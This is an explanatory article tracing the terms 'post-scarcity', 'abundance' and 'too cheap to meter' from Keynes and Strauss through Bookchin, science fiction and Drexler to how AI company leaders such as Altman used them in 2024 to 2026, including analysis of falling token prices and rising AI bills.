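# Post-scarcity, abundance and "too cheap to meter": history and meanings in the AI debate

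## Scarcity, Keynes's forecast and Strauss's unmetered electricity, 1930 to 1954

"Post-scarcity", "abundance", "age of abundance", "radical abundance" and "too cheap to meter" are terms for a future in which technology makes some or most goods plentiful. People who write about artificial intelligence use all five, with different meanings. "Too cheap to meter" is about the price of a single service, while "abundance" and its two variants are about the supply of goods in general. "Post-scarcity" is about whether anyone still goes without what they need or, for some writers, how society is organised.

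Much of this vocabulary draws on two forecasts. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that growth could end the struggle for subsistence within a century. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted household electricity "too cheap to meter". Keynes was right about more than his reputation suggests, and Strauss promised somewhat less than his critics suppose, although most people remember both forecasts as failures.

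### Scarcity, marginal cost and positional goods

In economics, scarcity is the condition in which having more of one thing means giving up some of another, whereas in ordinary speech "scarce" means rare. Under a definition published by Auburn University, a thing is scarce if anybody would take more of it for free. Cars are common in Los Angeles but scarce in this sense, because many residents would take another one if it were free. A very rich society can therefore still have scarcity everywhere. Scarcity of time is especially hard to eliminate, since an evening spent at a concert can't also be spent at home, whatever the ticket costs.

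Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, excluding the fixed cost of the plant or network. When a bus leaves with empty seats, one more passenger costs the company almost nothing. Someone still has to pay for the bus, the driver and the depot, so a marginal cost near zero does not determine the ticket price.

A positional good is one that people value because others have less of it. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), according to Econlib, an online economics library. The encyclopedia entry *Positional economy* lists top jobs, desirable neighbourhoods and the front seats at the opera as examples. Even a city rich enough to build a second opera house cannot put everyone in the front row. Growth gives people more money to bid for such goods but does little to increase the supply.

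### Keynes's argument

Keynes first gave his forecast as a talk to student societies in 1928. He reworked it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, after the Depression had begun (Pecchi and Piga, *Revisiting Keynes*, 2008). In the published essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he set the slump aside as temporary and asked how people might live a hundred years later.

Keynes based his forecast on compound growth. He argued that living standards had hardly changed in the four thousand years before 1700, with the best periods perhaps twice as comfortable as the worst. Then capital began to accumulate and technology to improve. As an illustration, he used the £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth invested from Francis Drake's Spanish plunder. He calculated that at 3¼ per cent a year it would have grown to £4 billion by 1930, equal to all of Britain's foreign investments. (Exact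 compounding over 350 years gives about £2.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects his argument.) He supposed that capital might grow by 2 per cent a year, which would multiply it about sevenfold in a century, while technical efficiency improved by more than 1 per cent a year. From this he predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years.

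Keynes's forecast that income would rise four- to eightfold in a hundred years is less bold than it sounds. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* for a hundred years multiplies its income by (1 + *g*)^100. A fourfold rise requires growth of about 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise about 2.1 per cent. Neither rate would be surprising in an industrial country today. The forecast was bolder in 1930 because, as Pecchi and Piga point out, growth had been very slow since the First World War and economists had little theory from which to predict a steady trend.

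Keynes then asked what people would want once they were that rich, and divided their needs into two classes. Absolute needs, such as food and warmth, are those we feel whatever our neighbours have, while relative needs are those we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above other people. He thought growth might meet the absolute needs sooner than anyone expected, after which people would prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer. But relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", he wrote, because they rise with the general standard of living. Much of the demand that comes from relative needs is for what Hirsch later called positional goods.

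Keynes predicted that within a hundred years growth might solve "the economic problem", his name for the struggle for subsistence, or at least bring a solution within sight. This is a much narrower claim than an end to scarcity, and it assumed "no important wars and no important increase in population".

Keynes based the fifteen-hour week, now the most famous part of the essay, on people's need to work rather than on a calculation of output per worker. He argued that evolution and habit had trained people to strive, and that most would be miserable with nothing to do. It would therefore be wise to share out whatever work remained, and three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy "the old Adam in most of us".

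Keynes worried that using leisure well would be mankind's "permanent problem", and he spoke of a general "nervous breakdown". He thought the idle rich of his own time, who had this leisure before everyone else, had mostly used it badly. He hoped later generations would do better and would come to regard the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. But he put that change of morals at least another hundred years off, since until then avarice would still be useful for building up capital. In the meantime he expected a temporary period of "technological unemployment", when ways of saving labour arrive faster than new uses for it.

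### How the forecast turned out

Keynes's income forecast was right, or too cautious. British real GDP per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, according to Crafts's *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), and Britain had grown more slowly than most advanced economies. The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse put Swiss real income in June 2026 at about six times its 1930 level. In Pecchi and Piga's volume, Fabrizio Zilibotti found average growth of 2.9 per cent a year over half a century, which would multiply income seventeenfold if sustained for 100 years. The forecast held even though the Second World War broke Keynes's condition about wars within a decade.

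Working hours have fallen but remain far above fifteen a week, or 780 a year. Crafts finds that British men worked about 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, or roughly 48 and 35 hours a week averaged over the whole year. Avenir Suisse gives similar figures for full-time workers in Switzerland, who worked 47 hours a week in 1930 and now work about 35 once holidays are counted. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Would you work fewer hours if your hourly wage doubled?* shows that hours in the United States have changed little since 1960.

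One explanation for why hours did not fall further is that a pay rise has two opposing effects. It makes people richer, so they can afford more time off (the income effect), but it also increases the pay they lose for each hour off (the substitution effect). CORE Econ's *Explaining our working hours* uses these effects to account for the American record, in which the income effect was stronger over the twentieth century but the substitution effect offset part of the gain in free time. Keynes's relative needs may also have kept hours long, since anyone who wants to stay ahead of the neighbours has to keep earning while the neighbours do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats long hours as a related coordination failure, driven more by competition than by taste. The evidence does not establish which of these explanations is right, but technology cannot be the whole explanation, because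 by 2019 Germans worked around 1,350 hours a year and Americans around 1,700 with much the same machines. Simple necessity does not explain the pattern either, since the economist Richard Freeman, another of Pecchi and Piga's contributors, observes that better-paid Americans now work longer hours than worse-paid ones, which reverses the old pattern.

Keynes's forecast looks more accurate when measured over a whole lifetime. A British man aged twenty in 1931 could expect under five years of retirement, while a man of the same age in 2011 could expect more than sixteen. Crafts calculates that expected lifetime hours outside paid work, excluding sleep, rose by 58 per cent. Keynes made no lifetime forecast, but Crafts calculates that he would have predicted a rise of 53 per cent, given a fifteen-hour week and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw. Hours outside paid work include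 housework. Leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, compared with a Keynes-style prediction of 56 per cent.

Avenir Suisse makes the stronger claim that lifetime working time for Swiss men has fallen by about half, from an average of more than 40 hours a week to roughly 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the fall, because the modern figure is for a university student who will start full-time work after 25, whereas the typical Swiss man of 1930 started at 16. In Crafts's figures, which begin at age twenty in both years, the share of waking life spent in paid work fell by about two-fifths, from 38.5 to 22.8 per cent.

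Keynes may not have meant the fifteen-hour week as a forecast for 2030. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, argues that Keynes did not, and that he expected a gradual change with no fixed endpoint. Keynes's text supports this reading. He gave a date for the rise in living standards and for the solving of the economic problem, but none for the fifteen-hour week, which he mentions in a passage about "many ages to come".

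The more damaging complaint is that Keynes neglected the question of who would receive this wealth. His "progressive countries" were Europe and North America, and he said little about how income would be divided within them. Robert Solow, whose work shaped modern growth theory, calls this "a serious flaw" in Pecchi and Piga's collection. Solow argues that if machines can easily replace workers, profits will take a growing share of income even while wages rise. Pecchi and Piga consider the extreme case of an economy run almost entirely by robots, where the wage share would be close to zero and workers could live only if they owned capital. The same worry recurs in arguments about what would stay scarce after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work people can do.

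### Strauss's speech

Keynes wrote about abundance in general, while Strauss made a prediction about electricity. On 16 September 1954, when the United States had no commercial nuclear power station in service, Strauss told the National Association of Science Writers in New York that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has since applied the phrase to intelligence.

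Unmetered electricity was one of several predictions Strauss made. He expected the same children to know great regional famines only as history, to travel quickly and safely over the seas, under them and through the air, and to live far longer as medicine came to understand ageing. He called this a forecast "for an age of peace", and Keynes had set much the same condition. Just before these predictions, Strauss listed some achievements of atomic science, among them the transmutation of elements, "all in 15 short years". The phrase most naturally refers to the years since the discovery of fission. *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* (Terzic, 2018) quotes the passage with the electricity before the list, which makes the fifteen years look like a deadline.

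Strauss also told the writers that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions," but that "as a person" he had no such inhibition. But he ran the agency in charge of American atomic energy, and critics of nuclear power have quoted his prediction ever since as a promise made by the industry.

### Fission or fusion?

Defenders of nuclear power reply to those critics that Strauss was not talking about fission reactors, the kind used in commercial plants, which split heavy atoms. In 1954 he championed Project Sherwood, a secret government programme on fusion, the joining of light atoms, but could not mention it in public. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, which defended the industry, cited a biographer, Strauss's son and former commission staff to argue that he had probably left the power source vague on purpose.

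In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, reviewed the evidence and found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. The staff suggestions for the speech concerned the civilian reactor programme, and the speech discussed fission at length. This evidence alone is not decisive, because drafting notes would be unlikely to mention a secret subject.

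Strauss's later remarks are stronger evidence of what he meant. A few days later, on the radio programme *Meet the Press*, reporters asked him about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", which were fission reactors. He replied that he expected his children and grandchildren to have power "too cheap to be metered", and compared it with the unmetered water of the day. He added that the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. In August 1955, when he could at last speak openly about fusion, he called it a "very" long-range prospect, stressing the "very". Secrecy could explain why he had not corrected the reporters earlier, but if he had privately expected cheap fusion power soon, he would have had every reason to say so in 1955. Wellock concludes that Strauss was predicting cheap fission power in the foreseeable future and was speaking only for himself.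 Both conclusions seem right.

### The bill without the fuel

The electricity companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade journal *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make it harder to explain to customers what they were paying for.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their objection. Suppose a household pays $100 a month for electricity, including $20 for fuel, and a new reactor makes the fuel free. If nothing else changes, the household still owes $80 for the power station, the wires, the interest on the money borrowed to build them, and the repair crews. The new reactor may well cost more to build than the old coal plant, in which case the household saves less than $20.

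Strauss, however, had predicted electricity too cheap to meter, not free electricity. A meter is worth installing only if charging by use gains the company more than it spends on the device, the readings and the bookkeeping. Where one more unit costs the company almost nothing, it may do better to charge everyone a flat fee. In the invented example, each household would pay $80 a month, whether it lit one lamp or heated every room. Terzic makes a rough estimate for an all-nuclear system of the 1950s. If fuel and other variable costs were 4 to 5 per cent of the cost of generation, and generation was 40 per cent of the bill, those variable costs came to between 1.6 and 2 per cent of what the customer paid. Metering, he assumed, also cost about 2 per cent of the bill, roughly as much as the variable costs.

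These are Terzic's assumptions, not figures from actual accounts, and they leave out how people behave when extra use costs them nothing. Households without meters have no reason to use less power on a cold evening when demand peaks, so the company must build more stations and thicker wires to meet that peak, and the flat fee goes up. Strauss's own comparison had a similar problem. New York homes paid a flat charge for water in 1954, as he would have known, but in the 1980s the city began to require water meters to get people to use less.

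## Post-scarcity and abundance in anarchism, science fiction and technology books, 1940s to 2013

In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, the American anarchist Murray Bookchin (1971) argued that industry could already provide enough for everyone, and that private property, social classes and the state had therefore lost whatever purpose they once had. He wrote most of the essays in the collection between 1965 and 1968. Bookchin wanted to abolish these institutions, whereas Keynes had no plan to overturn those of his day and expected morals to change slowly once growth had solved the economic problem.

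### Bookchin's threshold

Bookchin wrote that scarcity had historically given people a rationale for the patriarchal family, private property, class rule and the state. He thought automatic machinery had now removed that rationale. Machines could make other machines, outdo the strongest and most skilled workers, and calculate faster than the most gifted minds. He argued that a society could use them to produce food, housing, clothing and many luxuries with very little toil. He concluded that humanity stood "on the threshold of a post-scarcity society", and stressed "threshold" because no existing society had put its technology to that use.

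The threshold applied mainly to the United States and Western Europe. Bookchin wrote that the United States had more than half of the world's goods and little more than 5 per cent of its people. In May 1969 his allies in the student movement circulated the Radical Decentralist Project's leaflet *Toward a post-scarcity society* in Chicago. It described China, Vietnam and Cuba as still struggling with "unavoidable scarcity".

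For Bookchin, post-scarcity meant more than a large supply of goods. Defining it that way, he wrote, would be as absurd as defining a living organism as a large quantity of chemicals. He counted the social relations that keep people insecure as part of scarcity, and the life without bosses or rulers that plenty makes possible as part of post-scarcity. He called technology a precondition of freedom but warned that it also gave the state better weapons, surveillance and propaganda.

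This set Bookchin against a popular view of the time. According to *From Anti-Abundance to Anti-Anti-Abundance* (Ramírez, 2015), Americans between 1945 and about 1973 thought they were living in an "age of abundance", a phrase Elon Musk now uses about the future. In 1964 *Life* magazine described shoppers in a Maryland supermarket filling their trolleys with a plenty "no other country in the world has ever known". By Bookchin's definition, those shoppers did not live in a post-scarcity society.

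The meaning of "post-scarcity" was already in dispute when Bookchin's book came out. Tom Hayden, a leader of the student left, had warned in his book *The Trial* that the youth culture might slip into "post-scarcity hedonism", in which young people who had enough would become passive. In a footnote, Bookchin called this use of the word absurd. He thought that anyone who was still dominated, or content to see others dominated, had not reached post-scarcity.

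It is unclear who coined the word. The Chicago leaflet shows only that it was in use by May 1969. In *A Post-Affluence Critique*, a reply to a reviewer, Bookchin (1973) recalled writing on post-scarcity in the early 1950s for the magazine *Contemporary Issues*, but he may have written about the idea without using the word.

The theme owed much to Josef Weber, a German exile and former Trotskyist who led the small movement behind *Contemporary Issues*. Weber argued that political thought had revolved around poverty for millennia, and that scarcity always went with rule by a minority. He thought the majority could govern itself through open assemblies now that industry could produce a surplus. The historian Marcel van der Linden writes in *The Prehistory of Post-Scarcity Anarchism* that Bookchin often visited Weber every other day in the early 1950s, and that seven of the eight main points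 of Weber's theory reappear in Bookchin's book. Weber thought every science was in decline under capitalism, but Bookchin made an exception for ecology and based his case for small, decentralised communities on it.

Weber had also noticed that more production can make some kinds of scarcity worse. In 1950 he described New Yorkers fleeing the city by car and meeting tens of thousands of others fleeing in the same direction. Making enough cars for every family cannot give every family an empty road. Van der Linden thinks Weber's description anticipated Hirsch's book on positional goods.

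Jeremy Brecher, the reviewer Bookchin answered in 1973, had raised a similar difficulty. He asked, in effect, what would happen if the town of Troy dumped rubbish in water that people in Perth Amboy drink. Bookchin called the problem "preposterous" and accused Brecher of thinking like a manager, without considering how people would change. But Brecher had a point, because the same water cannot be both a dump and a clean supply. Even two towns of selfless anarchists would have to choose, so scarcity in the economist's sense would survive the end of hierarchy.

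In 1985, introducing the second edition, Bookchin admitted he had doubts about whether scarcity explained how hierarchy arose, but he kept the title. He now argued that capitalism multiplies needs as blindly as it produces goods, and that people require enough abundance to be able to stop and choose what they really want. He thought the market had loosened the customs that once kept needs in check, so a different society could bring needs under control again. Keynes, however, had feared that the wish to outdo other people might be insatiable. If he was right, Bookchin's kind of post-scarcity would be much harder to reach than Bookchin supposed.

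### Duplicators, replicators and the Culture

Novelists could skip the problem of how to produce abundance. William Stoddard, in *Economics in science fiction*, describes their method as assuming that scarcity is absent and then asking what follows. The answer depends a good deal on what the imagined machine can do and who controls it.

In Damon Knight's novel *A for Anything* (1961), an inventor sends pairs of a device called the Gismo to people around the world. A Gismo can duplicate any object, including another Gismo, so people can make more of them without factories. Civilisation collapses almost at once. Because material goods are now free, human labour is the only thing left worth having, but nobody needs to work for wages, so anyone who wants servants has to force them. Feudal lords end up ruling slaves, whom they copy with the Gismo.

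Knight's conclusion depends on the Gismo being unable to do chores. It can copy a dinner, but it can't serve one or clean up afterwards. If it could, much of the motive for slavery would have disappeared, though perhaps not all, since some people enjoy being obeyed.

In Philip K. Dick's story "Pay for the Printer" (1956), aliens copy consumer goods for the survivors of a nuclear war. By the time the copies begin to crumble, most people have forgotten how to make anything. Ramírez reads the story as an attack on American consumerism, in which a crude handmade cup is worth more than all the perfect copies.

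*Star Trek* has a machine much like Knight's, but the outcome is the opposite. In the later television series, set in the twenty-fourth century, a replicator turns energy into food, clothes or tools on request, and the United Federation of Planets, to which Earth belongs, has given up money. People still work, mostly for knowledge, reputation and the respect of their colleagues. In *Trekonomics* (2016), the French writer Manu Saadia argues that the replicator alone does not explain this. The Federation treats replicators as a public good that anyone may use, while the Ferengi, a trading species, charge for theirs. Saadia therefore calls post-scarcity "an organizational option for society", more than a matter of wealth.

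The comparison with the Ferengi is a good argument that a machine does not determine who benefits from it, but a weaker argument that a society could choose post-scarcity without the machine. *Star Trek* also gives the Federation a vast supply of energy. By Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², making a quarter of a kilogram of tea from pure energy would take about 6.2 terawatt-hours, roughly what a one-gigawatt power station produces in eight and a half months. With any ordinary power supply, replicators would make energy scarce, and the Federation would have to ration the goods they produce.

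The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks thought hard about how such a society might run. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains the background to his novels about the Culture, a civilisation of seven or eight humanoid species. Machines do its manufacturing, and artificial intelligences far beyond the human level, called Minds, do most of the planning. Human work is closer to a hobby. Banks also ruled out the slavery that Knight had left possible. The Culture gives its drudgery to machines too simple to be conscious, so neither people nor thinking machines have to do it.

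Banks derived this social order from the conditions of life in space as well as from abundance. He thought that people who live for generations in ships and artificial habitats would depend on one another to survive, and so would have to co-operate closely on board, while relations between habitats stayed loose. He summed this up as "socialism within, anarchy without", in a passage reprinted in Crooked Timber's *iain banks has died* (2013). He also believed, though he admitted the view was unfashionable, that a planned economy could be more productive than a market and morally better. The novels can't count as evidence for that, since Banks gave his planners almost unlimited intelligence.

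Banks did allow for some scarcity. In *Look to Windward* (2000), so many people want to hear a famous composer's new work in person that they start trading favours for tickets. Economic Science Fiction's *Banks, Iain M. The Culture series* points out that they partly reinvent money. The Minds could presumably give everyone a perfect recording, but a seat at the live performance is a positional good.

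Ursula Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) separates the freedom and abundance that Bookchin had joined. Her anarchists have a good deal of freedom, with no rulers and almost no property, but they live on a barren moon where drought can bring famine. Ramírez notes that scarcity itself holds them together, since nobody there could survive alone. Banks applies much the same reasoning about a hostile environment to his ships, but without the poverty. Knight's lords have plenty without freedom, so at least in fiction, neither half of Bookchin's definition guarantees the other.

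### Drexler's molecular factories

Software, which was already spreading in the 1980s, had some of the Gismo's properties. Anyone with a computer could copy a program at a marginal cost near zero and still have the original. An April 2026 column in Daily Friend, a South African opinion site, traces modern talk of abundance partly to the writer Stewart Brand, who said at a 1984 hackers' conference that "information wants to be free".

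The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way to bring physical goods closer to that condition. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", program-controlled machines of molecular size that would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions and bond them together. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they join amino acids one after another into a protein, following genetic instructions. Drexler's assemblers would work with many more materials, and because an assembler is itself made of molecules, it could build another assembler.

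He illustrated the consequence with a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so one machine becomes 2^36, or about 69 billion. Machinery is then no longer the expensive part of production, and the cost of a product falls towards that of its raw materials, energy and design.

Working at the scale of molecules matters because ordinary machines are hard to copy in full. A discussion on the P2P Foundation's *Post-Scarcity* page describes a hypothetical robot that builds more robots from sand and gravel. It would need equipment for mining, smelting and machining, and for making rubber, plastic and electronics, and might occupy several acres. A molecular factory could start from carbon and other common elements without smelting, and might fit on a desk.

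By the time of *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler had replaced the free-standing, self-copying assembler with something more like a conventional factory. Small machines would make tiny parts with every atom in its intended place, and larger machines would join these into bigger parts until the product was finished. He called this atomically precise manufacturing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later used "radical abundance" for the world he hopes will follow AGI. Drexler did not promise an end to all scarcity. In a chapter of *Engines of Creation* on the limits to growth, he argued that an exponentially growing population would eventually outrun any supply of matter, even with the resources of space.

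The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers could not work. To control a reaction, he said, a machine would have to handle many atoms at once in a tiny space, where its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines would need no such fingers because they would position whole reactive molecules, and he cited ribosomes and enzymes as proof that molecular machinery can build things. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and make a limited range of materials that excludes steel and silicon chips. Ribosomes do show that a molecular machine can build to instructions, but they don't settle whether anyone can make one that builds almost anything, as Drexler's economics require.

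Laboratories have since built some of the pieces. In 1989 researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. Chemists can now fold DNA into planned shapes, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three scientists who made molecules with moving parts, including a tiny motor. None of these comes close to a desktop factory for everyday goods, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

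### Diamandis and Kotler's pyramid

Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions for inventors, and the journalist Steven Kotler had a more modest aim. Their book *Abundance* (2012) arranges human needs in a pyramid, with food, water and shelter at the bottom, energy, education and access to information in the middle, and health and freedom at the top. They expected technology to bring these within everyone's reach in about a generation, but said they were not promising luxury.

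Diamandis and Kotler opened with the example of aluminium. It is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, but in the mid-nineteenth century it was precious because chemists had no cheap way to separate it from its ore. Electrolysis then made it cheap enough to wrap sandwiches in. Diamandis and Kotler concluded that many resources are scarce only because we can't yet get at them, and they expected "exponential technologies" to make water and energy abundant in the same way.

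Diamandis and Kotler call a technology exponential if its performance for a given price keeps doubling at regular intervals. Doubling every two years improves performance about a thousandfold (2^10) in twenty years. Computer chips had kept up roughly that pace for decades. As more of the work in biotechnology, robotics and other fields turned into computing, they expected those fields to speed up in the same way. Their best example was mobile phones, which hundreds of millions of people in poor countries got without ever having had a landline.

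Water is a harder case. Better computers can help engineers design a filter or find a leak, but someone still has to pump tonnes of water uphill, and physics sets a minimum energy for lifting each tonne that no computer can reduce. The phone is therefore weak evidence about the bottom of the pyramid, where needs are most urgent.

Fully achieving the goals in Diamandis and Kotler's pyramid would not end scarcity. If everyone had clean water, people would still compete for the house by the lake. In a 2012 interview on the P2P Foundation page, a futurist writing as "Singularity Utopia" distinguished "sufficient for all", which might still involve rationing, from post-scarcity, which would mean no limits and no prices. The futurist expected everything to be free by 2045. Diamandis and Kotler's pyramid fits "sufficient for all" better than post-scarcity.

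The environmentalist Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace International, made the most serious objection at the TED conference in 2012, where he and Diamandis both spoke. Gilding said the world economy already used resources as if it had one and a half Earths, so growth would have to stop, and he expected a crisis before people accepted this. Diamandis acknowledged climate change, extinctions and shortages of water and energy, but replied that people are good at spotting such problems and eventually solve them. He pointed out that the Earth receives thousands of times more energy from the sun than people use. This is a strong answer about energy but a weaker one about extinctions, because more energy will not bring back lost species.

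Long-term figures support Diamandis on poverty. The Daily Friend column puts the share of people in extreme poverty at more than 80 per cent in 1800 and less than 10 per cent today. Gilding could still be right, because he argued that the same growth had depleted the natural systems it depends on.

Diamandis has since raised his aims. In February 2026 he and the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross published *Solve Everything*, a 92-page plan for "achieving abundance by 2035" with the help of AI. The plan still includes ending hunger and educating everyone. But according to the Daily Friend column, its targets also include doubling healthy lifespan, uploading human minds, communicating with other species and developing "true nanotechnology", the goal Drexler had set forty years earlier.

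## How AI company leaders use the terms, 2024 to 2026

The leaders of the big AI companies use these terms for different goods. Sam Altman of OpenAI mostly means cheap intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means cheap energy and what it would make possible. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, means nearly all goods and services.

### Altman and the price of intelligence

On 18 July 2024 OpenAI released a small model called GPT-4o mini, and Altman announced it on social media as a step "towards intelligence too cheap to meter". Like other AI companies, OpenAI still charged business customers by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) gives the price as 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written. At that rate the model could read a long novel for about 2 cents.

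In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that "lower prices lead to much more use" (quoted in Willison, 2025). As evidence he cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That figure fits GPT-4o mini better than GPT-4o itself. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, which is 200 and 100 times the mini model's prices. OpenAI reported that users preferred the mini model to GPT-4 in conversation, so the comparison is fair for chat, though not necessarily for harder work.

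In the same essay, Altman expected the price of many goods to fall dramatically, but thought luxury goods and "inherently limited resources like land" might become much more expensive. He was therefore not promising post-scarcity in the sense of a world without prices.

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, went further that June and predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He wrote that with these and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. In his scenario, people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mine, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. Once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. He said this depended on developers first solving alignment, meaning that AI systems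 reliably do what people collectively want, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

The same essay includes the line, quoted by TechRadar, that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". Electricity is an odd benchmark for this, because it never became too cheap to meter itself. But a light user would need very little of it. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Someone who asks twenty questions a day would use about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs 37 cents at an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, too little for any company to bother billing by the question.

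Six weeks later Altman told an audience at the Federal Reserve that OpenAI was "about to deliver" intelligence too cheap to meter. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his claim that the company had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence more than tenfold a year for five years, which compounds to more than 100,000-fold. His example was a coding task that would once have taken an expert days and that AI had finished in five minutes for less than a dollar.

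Intelligence has no standard unit, so the size of the fall depends heavily on which task is used to measure it. The research group Epoch AI compared models of equal performance and found that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, by amounts that varied across tasks. At Altman's rate, the fall over those 23 months would have been about eightyfold. Epoch AI's finding is compatible with that rate but hardly confirms it, and Epoch AI measured what customers paid, whereas Altman was talking about cost.

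Altman expected people to keep wanting more even when intelligence is cheap. He told the Federal Reserve audience that people seem to want "unlimited stuff", and joked that he was still waiting for the four-hour week that the industrial revolution was supposed to bring. Keynes thought people would turn to non-economic purposes once they had met their absolute needs, but Altman thinks they will find new things to want, and new jobs to replace the "entire classes of jobs" that he expects to disappear.

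### "Too cheap to meter" and "on a meter"

On 11 March 2026 Altman spoke at an infrastructure summit in Washington held by the investment firm BlackRock. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI's ultimate goal was to make AI "too cheap to meter". But Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, shows that Altman added within a couple of minutes that intelligence would be a utility like electricity or water, and that "people buy it from us on a meter".

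Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* treated metered billing as Altman's real message and imagined someone unable to pay an intelligence bill. The article blamed AI companies for rising energy costs and noted that OpenAI had just dropped a planned data-centre expansion in Texas because of financing trouble. It also read the word "utility" as a hint that the government would have to subsidise AI. This inference is weak, because many utilities cover their costs from customers' bills, and Altman argued in the talk for more supply. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* (2026) reports a stronger concern, from unnamed analysts, that metered AI could concentrate power in the few providers with the most money. This could happen even if prices were low.

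Altman's own explanation was that OpenAI had never had enough computing power to meet demand. If that continued, he said, the company would have nothing to sell, or the price would rise until AI "goes to rich people", or society would ration it through central planning, which he thought almost always goes badly. He preferred to "flood the market", which requires data centres, power stations and chips, as well as more efficient models. He said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in the roughly sixteen months between o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason step by step, and GPT-5.4. He was still "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency per watt to allow more time for construction.

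The two remarks fit together if the first is about the price per unit and the second is about how the company charges. Many homes have a water meter, but few people think about the cost of filling a glass. Altman seems to use "too cheap to meter" to mean roughly "too cheap to worry about", since he said he wanted intelligence to be something the next generation "doesn't think about".

That is looser than the literal meaning of Strauss's phrase, which is that measuring each customer's use costs more than it is worth. This literal standard would be much harder for AI to meet than it was for electricity. An electricity company in the 1950s had to put a meter in every home and send someone to read it, whereas software can count tokens at almost no cost while the model runs. Tokens could become a thousand times cheaper and still be worth counting. Altman also expects some customers to spend millions,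 and "someday billions", of dollars on a single problem, and no seller would offer them a flat rate. The phrase is more likely to come true for ordinary household use, which OpenAI already gives away or sells mostly by monthly subscription.

### Falling prices and rising bills

A firm's AI bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses, so the bill rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose a firm uses 1 million tokens a day at $10 per million, and so pays $10 a day. If the price falls to $1 per million and the firm finds enough new uses for AI to buy 20 million tokens a day, it pays $20 a day. The firm may be delighted to get twenty times as much for twice the money, but its finance department will still track how much it uses.

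Something like this had happened by June 2026. Altman said that customers had never raised cost with him before, but that it was "all of a sudden a huge issue", as reported in Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). OpenAI's heaviest internal user was using 100 billion tokens a month. A little over six years earlier, the heaviest user had used about 100,000, a million-fold increase. If the price per token fell tenfold a year, it would also fall a million-fold in six years, and the heaviest user's bill would be unchanged.

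OpenAI then cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent. At the new prices, 100 billion tokens would cost between $20,000, if all were Luna input, and $1.2 million, if all were Terra output. The next day, 31 July, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, explained the reasoning behind the cuts in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). She defined abundance as intelligence that "keeps getting more capable, more affordable, and more valuable" to its users. Her definition sets no price or quantity at which intelligence would count as abundant.

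Friar also argued that customers should look at the cost of a successful outcome instead of the cost of a token. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs $10 per success on average, twice as much as a model that costs $5 per attempt and always succeeds. Her argument is sound, but it also means that customers can learn little from the token price alone. She was open about why OpenAI wants use to grow. She said that as intelligence gets cheaper, more work becomes worth doing, and the extra revenue helps pay for the next round of models and data centres.

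OpenAI's own researchers are an extreme case. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 a day by mid-August. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median at $2,400 a day at list prices. If the figures are comparable, daily use rose about 170-fold in under eight months, while OpenAI cut some of its prices. OpenAI does not pay list prices itself, but an outside laboratory working the same way would pay about $600,000 per researcher for 250 working days.

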